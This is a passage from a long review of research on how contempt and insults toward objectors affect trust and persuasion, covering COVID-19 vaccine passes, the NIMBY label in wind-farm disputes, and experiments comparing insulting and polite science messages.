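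Researchers were already running a daily survey of Danes, with 24,934 respondents in all. Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen (2024), in *Increased pressure lowered trust among unvaccinated during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that after the press conference, trust in the handling of the pandemic fell by 11 percentage points among unvaccinated people but stayed high among vaccinated people. The unvaccinated also became less motivated to join the collective effort against the virus.

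Yet Danes made 37,015 online vaccination bookings in the 24 hours after the announcement, more than three times as many as the day before (Associated Press, 2021). Some may have been for second or third doses, but the announcement still seems to have increased vaccinations while reducing trust in the government.

Because the surveys were daily, Jørgensen and colleagues could tie the loss of trust to a date, and comparison with vaccinated Danes shows that trust was not collapsing generally. Feeling hardened more among the people the government had targeted, a pattern that most of the nuclear and GM evidence does not show. But the surveys can't show whether unvaccinated Danes objected to the blame or to the pass. They had just learned that they would need a test to go to a bar, which would have annoyed many of them even if Frederiksen had announced it politely. To isolate the effect of contempt,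 researchers need experiments that change only the words, such as one using the insult "COVIDiots".

### Macron and the vaccinated majority

Sixteen months after his Amish joke, Macron showed the clearest open contempt for refusers of any head of state or government in Western Europe. In an interview published by Le Parisien on 4 January 2022, he said he really wanted to "emmerder" the unvaccinated, a vulgar word for annoy, and would keep doing so to the end. "That's the strategy," he added. He also called them irresponsible and unworthy of being considered citizens, according to The Korea Times (2022). Parliament was then debating a stricter pass that would no longer let people use a negative test to enter restaurants and cinemas or take long-distance trains.

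Lawmakers suspended their debate after Macron's remark, as Leicester and Corbet (2022) reported in *With salty language, Macron berates France's unvaccinated*. Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate in that spring's presidential election, accused him of waging war on part of the French people. But around 90% of French adults were fully vaccinated by then, and Vock (2022) argued in *Emmanuel Macron's vow to "piss off" the unvaccinated won't convince many* that Macron was telling this majority he was on their side. If so, the insult was meant for bystanders and supporters, and its effect on refusers hardly mattered.

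The conditions suited ridicule better than in Britain's GM dispute, where objectors were numerous. Macron won re-election in April, so the remark evidently did not ruin him, though it can't be credited with his victory. Vaccination figures for the month he made it can't show its effect, because the new pass and a record wave of infections were also prompting people to get vaccinated.

Existing political loyalties also affected how people heard Macron. His party had made more compulsory vaccination a flagship policy in 2017, and leading members of Le Pen's party and of the radical left had expressed doubts about vaccines or the requirements, as *Participation Beyond Compliance* recounts. Many of those he insulted would never have voted for him. Michael Bang Petersen, a Danish political scientist who worked on the press conference study, told Medical Xpress (2022) that moral condemnation might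 strengthen the feeling of exclusion that had led many people to refuse. This is plausible and fits the fall in Danish trust, but for France it remains a prediction.

### Blame between citizens

Contempt for refusers also spread among ordinary people. Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen (2022), in *Discriminatory attitudes against unvaccinated people during the pandemic*, studied it among 15,233 people in 21 countries. They described imaginary people to the participants, varying vaccination status, origin and other features at random so they could measure how much each one mattered. They asked, for example, how unhappy participants would be if a close relative married the person described.

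Vaccinated participants were 13 percentage points more likely to be unhappy about an unvaccinated in-law than a vaccinated one. The equivalent figure for an in-law who was an immigrant from the Middle East was 5 points. They also judged unvaccinated people less trustworthy and less competent, which combines the old charges of selfishness and ignorance. Across six countries, they disliked the unvaccinated about as much as drug addicts. In the United States, vaccinated people were 28 points less willing to let an unvaccinated person sit beside them on public transport and 7 points less willing to respect an unvaccinated person's freedom of speech on social media. Fear of infection could partly explain the reluctance to sit together, but not the difference on free speech.

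Unvaccinated participants mostly didn't return the hostility. Bor and colleagues explain this difference by people's dislike of free-riders, who enjoy a shared benefit without contributing. Hostility was stronger in countries where people generally trusted one another, and the researchers found no reliable link with how strict government measures had been.

Other surveys found hostility on both sides. *Asymmetric affective polarization regarding COVID-19 vaccination in six European countries* (Filsinger and Freitag, 2024) found that supporters and opponents of vaccination each favoured their own side and were hostile to the other. It grouped people by opinion rather than vaccination status, and someone can be unvaccinated without opposing vaccination. *Polarization in the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccinated people expressed more hate towards the unvaccinated than they received, while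 the unvaccinated expressed more hate towards the government.

None of these studies followed unvaccinated people to find out whether the hostility had changed their minds. *How perceived coercion polarizes unvaccinated people*, which had participants from China, the United States and Britain, suggests one way it might. People who felt coerced believed more conspiracy theories about vaccines, and among the unvaccinated, those who held such beliefs were more hostile to vaccinated people. But believing in a vaccine plot would also make people feel more coerced, so feeling coerced may not be what led to the beliefs.

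Public health messages might lead people to blame others even when the messages insult no one. Researchers surveyed more than 13,000 adults in eight countries four times between July 2023 and April 2024, asking why they supported vaccination and how they felt about people who disagreed. People who cited protecting others, protecting society or following social norms were more willing to have the vaccine, according to The University of Osaka's *The price of persuasion* (2025). They were also more hostile to people who disagreed with them, and this hostility was stronger among those who already supported vaccination.

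People who gave penalties as a reason were no more willing to have the vaccine, but they were less hostile to those who disagreed. Asako Miura, the senior researcher, suggests that penalties settle the question of fairness without placing moral blame on individuals. If so, force and contempt might partly substitute for each other, and fining refusers would give their neighbours less reason to despise them. The surveys can't establish this, because people who see vaccination as a duty may already have been quicker to condemn others, and the surveys recorded only stated intentions to vaccinate.

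### The United States under a vaccine critic

In the United States, President Joe Biden also combined compulsion with blame. In September 2021 he announced vaccination or testing rules that would cover about 100 million workers, and told those still refusing that "our patience is wearing thin". The Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers four months later.

On 13 February 2025 the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary by 52 votes to 48. Kennedy, a lawyer, had campaigned against vaccines for about two decades, though he rejects the label "anti-vaccine". In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, saying this would restore public confidence. In January 2026 his department cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main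 association of children's doctors, continued to recommend the fuller list.

Confidence did not return. The share of Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, for reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026, according to KFF, a health research organisation. Most of the fall came after Kennedy took office, and Democrats accounted for much of the latest drop. Democrats had not been the targets of the contempt of 2021, and their trust evidently depended on who was running the agency.

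Vaccination has fallen more slowly. According to the CDC, the share of kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, while the share with an exemption from at least one vaccine rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. Small national changes can leave local gaps, and the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1992. Nearly all of this decline in vaccination came before Kennedy's appointment, though he may have contributed to further declines since.

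Party identity explains more of the change in attitudes than any other single factor. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 58% in 2019 to 40% in 2024. Among Republicans and people who leaned Republican it fell from 52% to 26%, while among Democrats it fell from 67% to 63%. Part of the divide opened before a COVID-19 vaccine existed, and so before anyone could be scolded for refusing one. Researchers surveyed 1,018 Americans every month from March to August 2020 and found that intentions to get a future COVID-19 vaccine declined, mostly among Republicans, PsyPost reported. Republicans' intentions to get a flu vaccine also declined.

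But party loyalty does not settle why people refuse vaccines, since parties can take up existing grievances as well as create new ones. Yongjin Choi and Ashley Fox found that mistrust of public institutions predicted vaccine hesitancy better than trust in Donald Trump did, according to PsyPost. School closures, changing official advice, workplace mandates and the experience of being blamed could all have produced that mistrust. Childhood vaccination rates were also falling worldwide before the pandemic, which Cole, Schofer and Velasco (2023) connect to a broader backlash against the liberal order that followed the Second World War.

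Contempt may well have deepened distrust among people who were already refusing the vaccine, as the Danish figures suggest, and it gave politicians such as Le Pen a grievance to use. The evidence that it reduced how many people got vaccinated is much weaker. Anyone who blames contempt for the American decline would also have to explain why Republicans turned away so much more than Democrats, and why they had started to do so by the summer of 2020.

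## Wind farms: interviews and surveys that test the NIMBY label

Most people like wind power, unlike GM food and, for much of its history, nuclear power. This popularity makes it easy to accuse local opponents of selfishness, because they seem to want the turbines built near somebody else.

The acronym NIMBY emerged in the 1980s, and social scientists have argued about it since. The Dutch social scientist Maarten Wolsink defines NIMBYs narrowly, as people who have a positive attitude to a technology but resist a nearby project because of its drawbacks for them personally. Researchers can test this accusation more easily than the accusation of phobia. By Wolsink's definition, people are not NIMBYs if they dislike wind turbines everywhere or would object just as much to the same project in another county.

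### Popular in general, opposed locally

About 80% of British people supported wind energy in surveys in the early 2000s, but only a quarter of the capacity that companies had contracted to build was operating. *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions* (Bell, Gray and Haggett, 2005) called this mismatch the social gap and distinguished it from an individual gap, in which the same person supports wind power in general but fights a particular wind farm. People who blame the social gap on NIMBYs assume that it consists of many individual gaps, but the paper offered two explanations that don't require individual gaps.

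One explanation is that a minority controls the decisions. Developers usually choose a site, announce it and then defend it, which invites criticism more than support. Opponents also have more reason to take part, because a letter of objection might save a view the writer sees every day, while a letter supporting one wind farm does almost nothing for the climate. At Carno in central Wales, a consultation in 1994 drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, a survey of a random sample of people living near an existing wind farm a few miles away found 74% in favour of it and 23% against. The comparison is imperfect because opposition often falls after construction. The Carno project also got permission despite the objections.

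The other explanation is that people support wind power with conditions. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, for example, welcomed renewable energy as long as it did not damage the countryside. Pollsters usually ask whether people favour wind energy and don't let them add such conditions. Someone who favours wind energy in a poll and then rejects a badly placed wind farm may therefore be applying the same principle both times.

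The third explanation is self-interest, which Bell and colleagues described as free-riding. A few turbines make a negligible difference to the climate, but they may spoil somebody's favourite walk. If everyone reasons this way, no wind farms are built even though everyone supports wind power. Bell and colleagues expected all three explanations to play some part but did not claim to know how much each contributed.

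The gap between public support for wind farms and planning approvals may be smaller than researchers thought. Aitken (2010), in *Why We Still Don't Understand the Social Aspects of Wind Power*, criticised researchers for citing polls without asking who had commissioned them or how the pollsters had chosen their samples. Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'*, found support of around 80% in seven British surveys from 2003 to 2011. But UK planning authorities had approved more than half of the onshore wind farms they decided on between 2004 and 2010, and an earlier figure for Scotland alone was over 90%. The gap looked wider when measured by construction, since developers applied to build 854 wind farms in those years and built 201. Some of the rest may have been built later, and developers may have withdrawn others for reasons unrelated to protest.

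### How many opponents are NIMBYs

In a paper published in 2000, Wolsink sorted people who resist wind farms into four types:

- People who favour wind power but don't want turbines near their homes.
- People who reject wind turbines everywhere.
- People who were in favour at first and turned against wind power during the dispute.
- People who accept wind power but think that a particular plan is a bad one.

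Only the first type are NIMBYs. The third type matters most for the claim about dismissive framing, because it would include any supporters driven away by a developer's contempt.

*Beyond NIMBYism* (Devine-Wright, 2004) summarises a survey by Wolsink at three Dutch wind farm sites. Only 24% of respondents agreed that wind farms should go somewhere else. Wolsink also tried to explain why some people had signed petitions, written letters or attended meetings. People's attitude to the local wind farm helped to explain 28% of the variation, and NIMBY beliefs added only 4%. That attitude depended mainly on how people thought the turbines looked. Wolsink concluded that people who opposed wind power locally did not favour it anywhere else.

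The 4% may understate the role of selfishness. People who dislike a wind farm for selfish reasons will also report a negative attitude to it, so the statistics may count their selfishness as part of that attitude. Still, other Dutch evidence suggests that selfishness plays a small role. In a study by Hoepman, 66% would accept more turbines in their own community and 61% in the wider region, whereas NIMBYs would be expected to prefer the region. Wolsink wrote that the NIMBY syndrome "really exists" but that its significance is very limited.

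Bell and colleagues reviewed the research again in 2013 and found that opponents most often raised concerns about the landscape. Complaints about fairness were also very common. Some were about the procedure, for instance when an energy company had chosen a site before asking anyone. Others were about the distribution of money, because the company makes a profit and the landowner collects rent while the neighbours have to look at the turbines.

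They also added a type of objector, the place-protector, who values a particular place because of a life spent there. Like a NIMBY, a place-protector might accept the same turbines in another valley, but the two have different reasons and would probably be persuaded by different things.

| Type of objector | Would they accept a similar wind farm elsewhere? | What might win them over |
|---|---|---|
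| NIMBY | Yes, even if the neighbours there suffered in the same way | Money or another personal benefit |
| Place-protector | Perhaps, because their attachment is to this place | A different site; money is less likely to work |
| Qualified supporter | Only if it met the conditions that the local one fails | A better design or site, or a fairer procedure |
| Unqualified opponent | No | Probably nothing that a developer can offer |

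These people are hard to tell apart because selfish arguments rarely win public debates, so a real NIMBY has good reason to talk about birds and scenery instead. Even concern about house prices doesn't identify a NIMBY, because someone who objects to any wind farm that lowers house prices, not just one near their own home, is a qualified supporter. Bell and colleagues concluded in 2013 that self-interested NIMBYs were probably rare, but that the evidence for this was weaker than much of the literature suggested, because most studies had not been designed to find them.

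### Distance and money

If opposition were mostly selfish, people closest to the turbines should usually like them least. The evidence is mixed. Devine-Wright cites a Danish study in which people living within 500 metres of a turbine were somewhat more positive than people further away, and a study of three Scottish wind farms in which the nearest residents were also more likely to mention good points. But at Altamont Pass in California, people who lived closer liked the turbines slightly less. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, 2019) cites further studies on each side.

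How close people live to a turbine is a poor test of the NIMBY label. The landowner who collects the rent often lives closest, and people with strong objections may have moved away. People near a noisy turbine also know more about the noise than people who only read about it, so their complaint may be accurate as well as self-interested.

Money affects supporters too, though people rarely call them selfish for it. In a national American survey, people whose families received compensation from a wind project viewed it more positively, even after the researchers allowed for the look and sound of the turbines. In Denmark, where local co-operatives own many wind farms, shareholders are also more positive than other people, though enthusiasts may be more likely to buy shares.

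### What developers thought of their opponents

Researchers asked objectors about their motives for years before many asked developers what they believed about objectors. In *An array of deficits*, Burningham, Barnett and Walker (2015) analysed interviews from 2007 and 2008 with 19 people in the British renewable energy industry, including developers, manufacturers, consultants and marketing staff.

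The interviewees rarely used the word NIMBY, and some knew why people objected to it. One developer said he would be careful not to use "insulting terms like that". But most still described opponents much as the label does. They thought opponents were misinformed rather than uninformed, and blamed newspapers and the internet for spreading myths about birds, bats and noise. They also thought opponents were emotional. A marketing man described a supporter as "just a normal person" and an opponent as "Mr Angry".

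They often doubted that opponents meant what they said. One interviewee was preparing for a meeting with "fairly well heeled middle class house owners". He expected questions about dead birds and turbine blades flying off and coming through roofs, but believed the real issue was house prices. He may have been right about that meeting, but nothing the residents said could have proved him wrong, because he would have taken any other concern as a disguise for worry about house prices.

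The interviewees were especially suspicious of people who had recently moved to the countryside. A developer recalled that anyone who came in with a local accent would "probably give us an easy time". Burningham and colleagues point out that the interviewees accused only opponents of self-interest, although developers have interests too. The interviewees had met opponents in person but knew of supporters mostly through polls. They cited polls showing 70% to 80% support and concluded that the people at their meetings were a noisy minority.

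Some of their beliefs were correct. *What makes people dislike wind?* (Marshall, 2017) reports that studies have consistently found no health risk from turbines, although fear of one can create opposition. The same people also answered some objections instead of dismissing them. Several took worried residents to hear a working wind farm for themselves, and one said that people with concerns about noise always came back without them.

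They dealt less well with the industry's past. A consultant admitted that an old subsidy scheme had put wind farms in places "where they really shouldn't have been put", and that this had prompted many opposition groups to form. He and others thought these mistakes no longer mattered because the industry had learned from them. Residents had little reason to take that on trust, just as the Cumbrian farmers had not forgotten how the authorities behaved after the Windscale fire.

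These beliefs affected how companies consulted people. In an earlier analysis from the same research project, Barnett and colleagues found that developers who expected hostility preferred to hand out information from the top down. Residents then often felt that nobody had taken their concerns seriously, which added to their discontent. The developer could then take their anger as confirmation that they were unreasonable. The 19 interviews can't show how often that happens, because they record only the industry's side, but they do show that a company can stop using an insulting word while still holding the belief behind it.

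### The neighbours of American turbines

Joseph Rand and Ben Hoen of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reviewed more than 130 papers, mostly on North America, in *Thirty Years of North American Wind Energy Acceptance Research* (2017). The review calls the NIMBY explanation "invalid". It finds that acceptance is strongly linked to the economic effects on an area, and that annoyance and opposition are strongly linked to the sight and sound of turbines. According to Marshall's account of the review, income, education and gender do little to explain attitudes. "Invalid" is too strong if, as Bell and colleagues argued, most studies could not have identified a NIMBY. But the review shows that researchers can explain much local opposition without assuming that opponents are selfish.

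Many of the papers examined one or two controversial wind farms, which may not be typical. To avoid this, the laboratory and its partners surveyed 1,705 people in 2016, drawn at random from homes within 8 km of a large turbine. Hoen and colleagues report that 57% had a positive attitude to their local wind project, 34% were neutral and 8% were negative. Hearing the turbines was associated with a less positive attitude, but living very close to them was not.

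These figures are somewhat skewed in the industry's favor. Fewer than one in five of the people contacted took part. Only 1% of the sample, weighted to match the population, lived within 0.8 km of a turbine, and 94% could not hear one from home. People who moved in after construction were also more positive than earlier residents, probably because buyers who disliked turbines went elsewhere.

*Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) focuses on about 900 residents who lived in the area before a wind project was built and knew it was coming. About 41% thought the planning process had been moderately or very fair, 22% thought it slightly fair or not fair at all, and a quarter didn't know. Only 13% thought they had personally had a say, but 48% agreed that the developer had been open and transparent, while 18% disagreed.

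The developer's openness predicted people's sense of fairness better than anything else about the process. On a fairness scale from 0 to 8, each step towards agreeing that the developer had been open went with a rise of almost one point. The rise was about a third of a point for each step towards agreeing that the community could influence the outcome, and about a fifth for each step towards agreeing that one had a say oneself. A company that tells people the truth may therefore gain more than one that holds extra meetings but discloses nothing.

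People who thought the process was fair also had better attitudes to the project. After allowing for the look and sound of the turbines, the difference between the least fair and fairest ratings of the process corresponded to about one point on a five-point attitude scale, roughly the distance from neutral to positive.

### Fairness and attitude in both directions

The simplest reading is that fair treatment makes people like a wind farm more. Research on procedural fairness suggests that people who got honest answers and had some influence may accept a result they would otherwise have fought.

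But people's attitudes to wind power could also shape how they remember the process. In the same survey, a favourable view of wind power in general strongly predicted thinking that the local process had been fair. So did having a turbine on one's own land, though landowners also negotiate directly with the company and may really have been treated better. The result can also greatly change how people judge a process, as it did for the Windscale objectors, who praised the judge before his verdict and attacked him after it.

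A third possibility is that the quality of the project affects both. A developer with a well-placed wind farm has little to lose by being open about it, while one with a noisy wind farm close to houses has more to hide. In that case, more openness would not help the second developer much, because it would draw attention to the noise.

The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. People answered it only once, on average about six years after the turbines went up, and had to recall how they had felt before construction. It also covered only completed wind farms, so it missed places where opponents had blocked a project.

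Residents also said whether the planning process had changed their opinion of the project. About two-thirds said it had not or that they didn't know. Another 20% said it had made them more positive and 13% more negative, including 7.6% who had become much more negative. Some of the last group probably resemble Wolsink's third type, the supporters who turned against wind power during a dispute. People can misjudge what changed their minds, but these answers are closer to evidence of hardening than a correlation between fairness and attitude is.

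### Small groups with large effects

Opposition to wind farms can have selfish effects even if few opponents are NIMBYs. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (2023), by the American political scientist Leah Stokes and colleagues, examined wind projects from 2000 to 2016. About 17% of the American projects and 18% of the Canadian ones faced significant opposition. The share rose from roughly one in ten in the early 2000s to nearly one in four in 2016. The protests were small, with a median of 23 participants in the United States and 34 in Canada.

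Opposition to wind farms was more likely in areas with a higher proportion of white residents in the United States, and in wealthier areas in Canada. Stokes and colleagues called this "energy privilege", because stopping a wind farm helps to keep fossil fuel plants running, and those plants often pollute poorer communities and communities of colour. This is the best argument for the moral complaint behind the NIMBY label, and it applies even when protesters act out of a sincere love of the landscape.

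Evidence from England also suggests that wealth and connections help opponents block wind farms. Bell and colleagues cite a study in which developers were more likely to lose planning appeals in areas with higher life expectancy, higher election turnout and more second homes.

In 2009 the Canadian province of Ontario overruled such opponents by taking away municipalities' planning powers over wind farms, and its premier, Dalton McGuinty, promised not to let NIMBYism stand in the way. In an earlier study, published in 2016, Stokes found that the governing party then lost between 4% and 10% of the vote near turbines, an effect that reached about 3 km. Voters punished only the provincial government, so they evidently knew who was responsible.

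The Ontario result is a real distance effect, in which local anger turned into political losses, but it is weaker evidence about contempt. Everyone in the province could hear McGuinty criticise NIMBYs, yet the losses were concentrated near the turbines, which suggests that the turbines and the loss of local control mattered more than the word. The remark could still have offended people living near the turbines more than anyone else, because they were its targets. As with the Danish press conference on vaccine passes, the same people faced both the insult and the imposition, so the two effects are hard to separate.

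The wind industry lost more in England. In 2015 the British government ended subsidies for new onshore wind farms and made local backing a condition of planning permission in England. Construction there almost stopped, and the restrictions lasted until a new government lifted them in 2024. Most people still told pollsters they favoured wind power, so national polls were a poor guide to the industry's legitimacy in the places where it wanted to build. Subsidy costs and damage to the landscape are enough to explain why Conservative politicians turned against onshore wind, and it is unclear whether the industry's view of its opponents made any difference.

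### Hearing the word

Residents can feel accused of NIMBYism even by companies that avoid the term. The developer who refused to use insulting terms said that members of the public still complained, "you're just calling us NIMBYs". Ed Miliband, then the UK's climate change secretary, was less careful in 2009, when he suggested that opposing wind farms should be "socially unacceptable". This was an open attempt to enforce a norm through embarrassment, which is one way contempt might work.

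The NIMBY label was unlikely to silence opponents who thought their neighbours agreed with them. Bray (2018), in *The Democratic Deficit in Wind Farm Siting*, studied two proposed wind farms in East Yorkshire and found that opponents took a more active part in the planning process than supporters and wrongly believed they were the majority. Local newspapers had treated opposition as more legitimate than support, which may help to explain the mistake. In places like these, supporters are more likely than opponents to keep quiet.

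Claire Haggett, who worked on both studies of the social gap, told a seminar reported in agendaNi's *Listening the key to local acceptance* that the word NIMBY is always an insult. She argued that it obscures people's reasons for protesting and ignores objectors who live nowhere near the wind farm. Burningham and colleagues suggested that the label might be self-fulfilling, provoking the hostility it describes, but they did not measure this effect and interviewed no residents. The American survey asked whether developers had been open, but not whether anyone had called people selfish.

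The NIMBY label is therefore probably inaccurate for most of the people it is applied to. But none of these studies compares residents who heard the label with similar residents who did not, so we can't tell whether people whom developers wrongly call NIMBYs become stronger opponents or object just as they did before.

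## Experiments on insulting and polite messages

Experiments can compare people who heard an insult with similar people who did not, a comparison missing from the wind farm studies. Some of the material came from real insults. Yuan's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Understanding the Effects of Aggressive and Polite Communication Styles*, gives examples from the American vaccine dispute, including a paediatrician who spoke of "dumb people" in The New York Times. On the talk show Jimmy Kimmel Live, doctors also attacked parents who refuse vaccines, in a clip that had almost six million views by late 2015.

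### One article in three tones

In an online experiment by Yuan, 288 American parents of young children each read one of three messages about vaccination. For the insulting message, Yuan used a blog post titled "To dumb parents who do not vaccinate their children" almost unchanged. It called unvaccinated children "little walking biohazards". Yuan cut the attacks to make a neutral version, then wrote a polite one that referred to "our closest friends" and respected each parent's right to decide.

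In a second experiment, 416 people who shopped for groceries and followed science or health news read an article about GM food. The insulting headline was "GMO Alarmists Are Misinformed Idiots", the neutral one called sceptics misinformed, and the polite one said that "worriers" had been misled. In both experiments, readers rated the article's quality, including how convincing and logical it was, and the writer's likeability.

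| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Insulting | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: quality of the article | 4.88 | 5.54 | 5.74 |
| Vaccines: likeability of the writer | 3.43 | 4.27 | 5.19 |
| GM food: quality of the article | 3.87 | 4.91 | 5.17 |
| GM food: likeability of the writer | 3.02 | 4.56 | 5.07 |

Readers of the neutral vaccine article rated its quality 0.66 points higher than readers of the insulting version did. The standard deviation, which measures how much ratings varied among readers of the same version, was about 1.5 points. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a standardised effect, known as Cohen's d, of about 0.43. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the neutral version will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the insulting one about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if the insults made no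 difference. For the likeability of the GM writer, d is about 1.0 and the figure rises to 76 in 100. The insults therefore damaged the writer's image more than the argument.

Friendly wording made the writer more likeable than neutral wording did, but it did not make either article significantly more convincing. A company may therefore gain more from dropping insults than from adding warm phrases.

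All three versions attributed opposition to a lack of knowledge. In the insulting GM article, people who doubted the safety of the food "keep their heads buried in the sand". In the neutral one they "have failed to keep up with the science", and in the polite one they "have not had the opportunity to keep up with the science". Yuan compared rude and courteous forms of the same charge, so the results are weak evidence of how readers would respond to a writer who took the objections seriously.

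Yuan also asked readers for their views on vaccines and GM food only before they read the article. The experiments can show that readers disliked the insults, but not that anyone's opposition hardened.

### Expectancy violation

Yuan explained the results with expectancy violation theory. People expect others to behave in certain ways, partly because of what usually happens and partly because of what they think is proper. When somebody breaks these expectations, people pay more attention and their attitudes shift more, in the speaker's favor if the surprise is pleasant and against the speaker if it is unpleasant. Unlike reactance, this doesn't require the audience to feel any pressure, so an insult could also put off a bystander who has no opinion to defend.

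The GM experiment tested the theory by varying who readers thought the writer was. Half believed that he was Dr Alex Johnson, a food scientist at a leading university, and half saw the same photograph but believed that he was Mr Alex Johnson, a father of three. Readers found the insulting article much more out of character for the scientist (5.81 out of 7) than for the father (3.89). They also found the neutral article more out of character for the scientist, perhaps because they didn't expect a scientist to write a chatty blog post. The insults did not harm readers' opinion of the scientist significantly more than their opinion of the father, and readers of the insulting version disliked the two about equally.

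People expect different behaviour from scientists, but it's less clear that this made the insults more damaging. In Yuan's statistical model, broken expectations accounted for the whole effect on the article's quality and part of the effect on likeability in both experiments. But Yuan measured those expectations after people had read the article, for example by asking whether the writing was appropriate for a scientist. Someone who dislikes an article will probably also call it inappropriate, so the dislike may have come first.

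### Reactions among supporters

The parents in the vaccine experiment rated vaccination 6.03 out of 7 on average, so a post addressed to "dumb parents" who refuse vaccines insulted very few of its readers. The low ratings came mostly from people who agreed with the writer. The more strongly parents favoured vaccination, the more the insulting and polite versions differed in how far they broke those parents' expectations.

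Supporters may also have reacted badly to insults in messages about climate change. In *It's Global Warming, Stupid*, Yuan and Lu (2020) gave 423 people blog messages of varying aggressiveness and measured how strongly they intended to act in environmentally friendly ways. More aggressive messages provoked more reactance and violated readers' expectations more. Liberals, who in the United States tend to worry more about climate change, responded more negatively than conservatives. Insults may embarrass a cause's own side, or conservatives may have started with weaker intentions, which had less room to fall.

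*Call them COVIDiots* (Chu, Yuan and Liu, 2021) reports that people who already favoured GM food preferred an aggressive writer to a polite one. Such people were probably a minority in Yuan's sample, where the average attitude to GM food was 3.56 out of 7, slightly below the midpoint, and readers as a whole still much preferred the polite writer. The result fits the idea that contempt can rally supporters, whereas the vaccine and climate results suggest that it can put them off. Supporters of different technologies may react differently, so a company can't assume that its own supporters will like the insults.

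Aggression might also make an argument seem stronger. *Does being a jerk work?* (Yuan, Besley and Lou, 2018) reports two experiments on aggressive blog posts by scientists. Readers liked an aggressive scientist less, but there were signs that they rated the message more highly. In the dissertation experiments, readers rated the insulting articles lower on quality as well, so any such advantage is unreliable.

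### Jokes and rude comments

Jokes carry a similar risk. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) had 723 people listen to a scientist talking about renewable energy with gentle satire, harsh satire or no satire. According to the University of Utah's *New Study Explores How Satirical Humor Affects Trust in Scientists*, the subject was enhanced geothermal systems, which get energy from underground heat, and professional science comedy writers supplied the jokes.

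Both kinds of satire sounded more aggressive than the clip without any, and people who heard more aggression trusted the scientist less. Part of this link could run the other way, because the researchers assigned the jokes but not how aggressive people found them, and people who distrust a scientist may hear hostility in a harmless joke. Yeo had expected better results from humour. Even gentle satire sounded more aggressive, which is a reason to doubt that a light touch makes mockery safe.

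Amusement can offset some of the damage. *Wit meets wisdom* (Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2025) tested scientists' jokes about AI on Twitter/X and found that people who were more amused also liked the scientist more. A joke's effect may therefore depend on whether the audience finds it funny, and opponents of a technology are the people least likely to laugh at jokes about themselves.

Insults between members of the public can matter too. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) chose nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, as their topic because most people knew little about it. They produced a balanced news story with a science writer, and more than 1,000 people read it, according to the radio station WFDD. Some participants saw civil reader comments with the story, and others saw rude ones.

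The rude comments made readers' views of nanotechnology's risks diverge more according to how religious they were and how much they already supported the technology. The participants only read the comments, so this is evidence about bystanders. The result suggests that a rude dispute may lead people to fall back on their existing loyalties instead of weighing the information, which would help an industry with some readers and hurt it with others.

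The finding has not held up everywhere. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), a replication at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned 162 people to read about either nanotechnology or nuclear power. Rude comments polarised readers only on nuclear power, and the effect depended on their prior attitudes. With roughly 80 people per technology, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on nanotechnology. Still, the result makes some sense, because people without an opinion on a technology can hardly retreat to one when they read rude comments. *Toxic Talk*, a later paper on rude comments, also describes the original effect as strongest among people who already held firm opinions.

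### The angry doctor

Most of these studies measured what people thought of a message or its writer, but Chu and colleagues also asked whether people would follow the message's advice. Between 29 April and 14 May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 464 students at universities in Texas, Illinois and New York read a letter from a doctor asking them to stay at home. In the insulting version, the doctor complained of people's "stupidity and selfishness", while the neutral version asked everyone to follow instructions based on science. The doctor worked either in the student's own state or in another.

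As in Yuan's experiments, the insults broke students' expectations. But the insulting letter seemed slightly more persuasive. On five-point scales, it raised support for measures such as lockdowns by 0.20 points and intentions to take precautions like distancing and wearing a mask by 0.14 points. These figures control for broken expectations, which slightly weakened the letter's effect. Without that control, the gains were about 0.14 and 0.11 points, an effect size (d) below 0.2.

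Chu and colleagues proposed that the reaction depends on how people explain the outburst. Students who felt similar to the doctor might take the anger as a sign that the situation was serious, while those who felt distant might conclude that the doctor was a hostile person.

The results partly supported this. Among students who felt close to the doctor, broken expectations went with a greater sense of danger, which in turn went with more willingness to comply. Among students who felt distant, broken expectations went with a bigger drop in the doctor's likeability. The gain from closeness was very small, about 0.04 points on the five-point scale of support for lockdown measures. How much students liked the doctor made no significant difference to their willingness to comply, so a less likeable doctor is not necessarily less persuasive.

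The weakness is how the researchers established closeness. Moving the doctor to another state changed how similar the doctor seemed only among roughly the least empathetic third of students. Otherwise, closeness came from the students' existing feelings, and those who already agreed with the doctor probably felt closer for that reason. The students also strongly supported lockdown measures, averaging 4.28 out of 5, so the insults were mostly aimed at other people.

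By contrast, Yuan and Colin Kuehl reported in 2023 that aggressive messages about climate change reduced support for climate policy, according to Torres Vera, writing for the website SciComm Bites. An angry letter about a new disease in the spring of 2020 may have conveyed real urgency, while anger about climate change was already familiar. If so, contempt might help in a sudden emergency, but that would be of little use to an industry seeking permission to build something.

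### Ridicule and labels

The best experimental evidence that ridicule can work comes from Hungary. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 people and analysed the 709 who listened to the recordings to the end. Everyone heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union were secretly exploiting Hungary, and then said how far they agreed.

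They then heard one of four recordings:

- A rational reply used figures and pointed out errors of logic.
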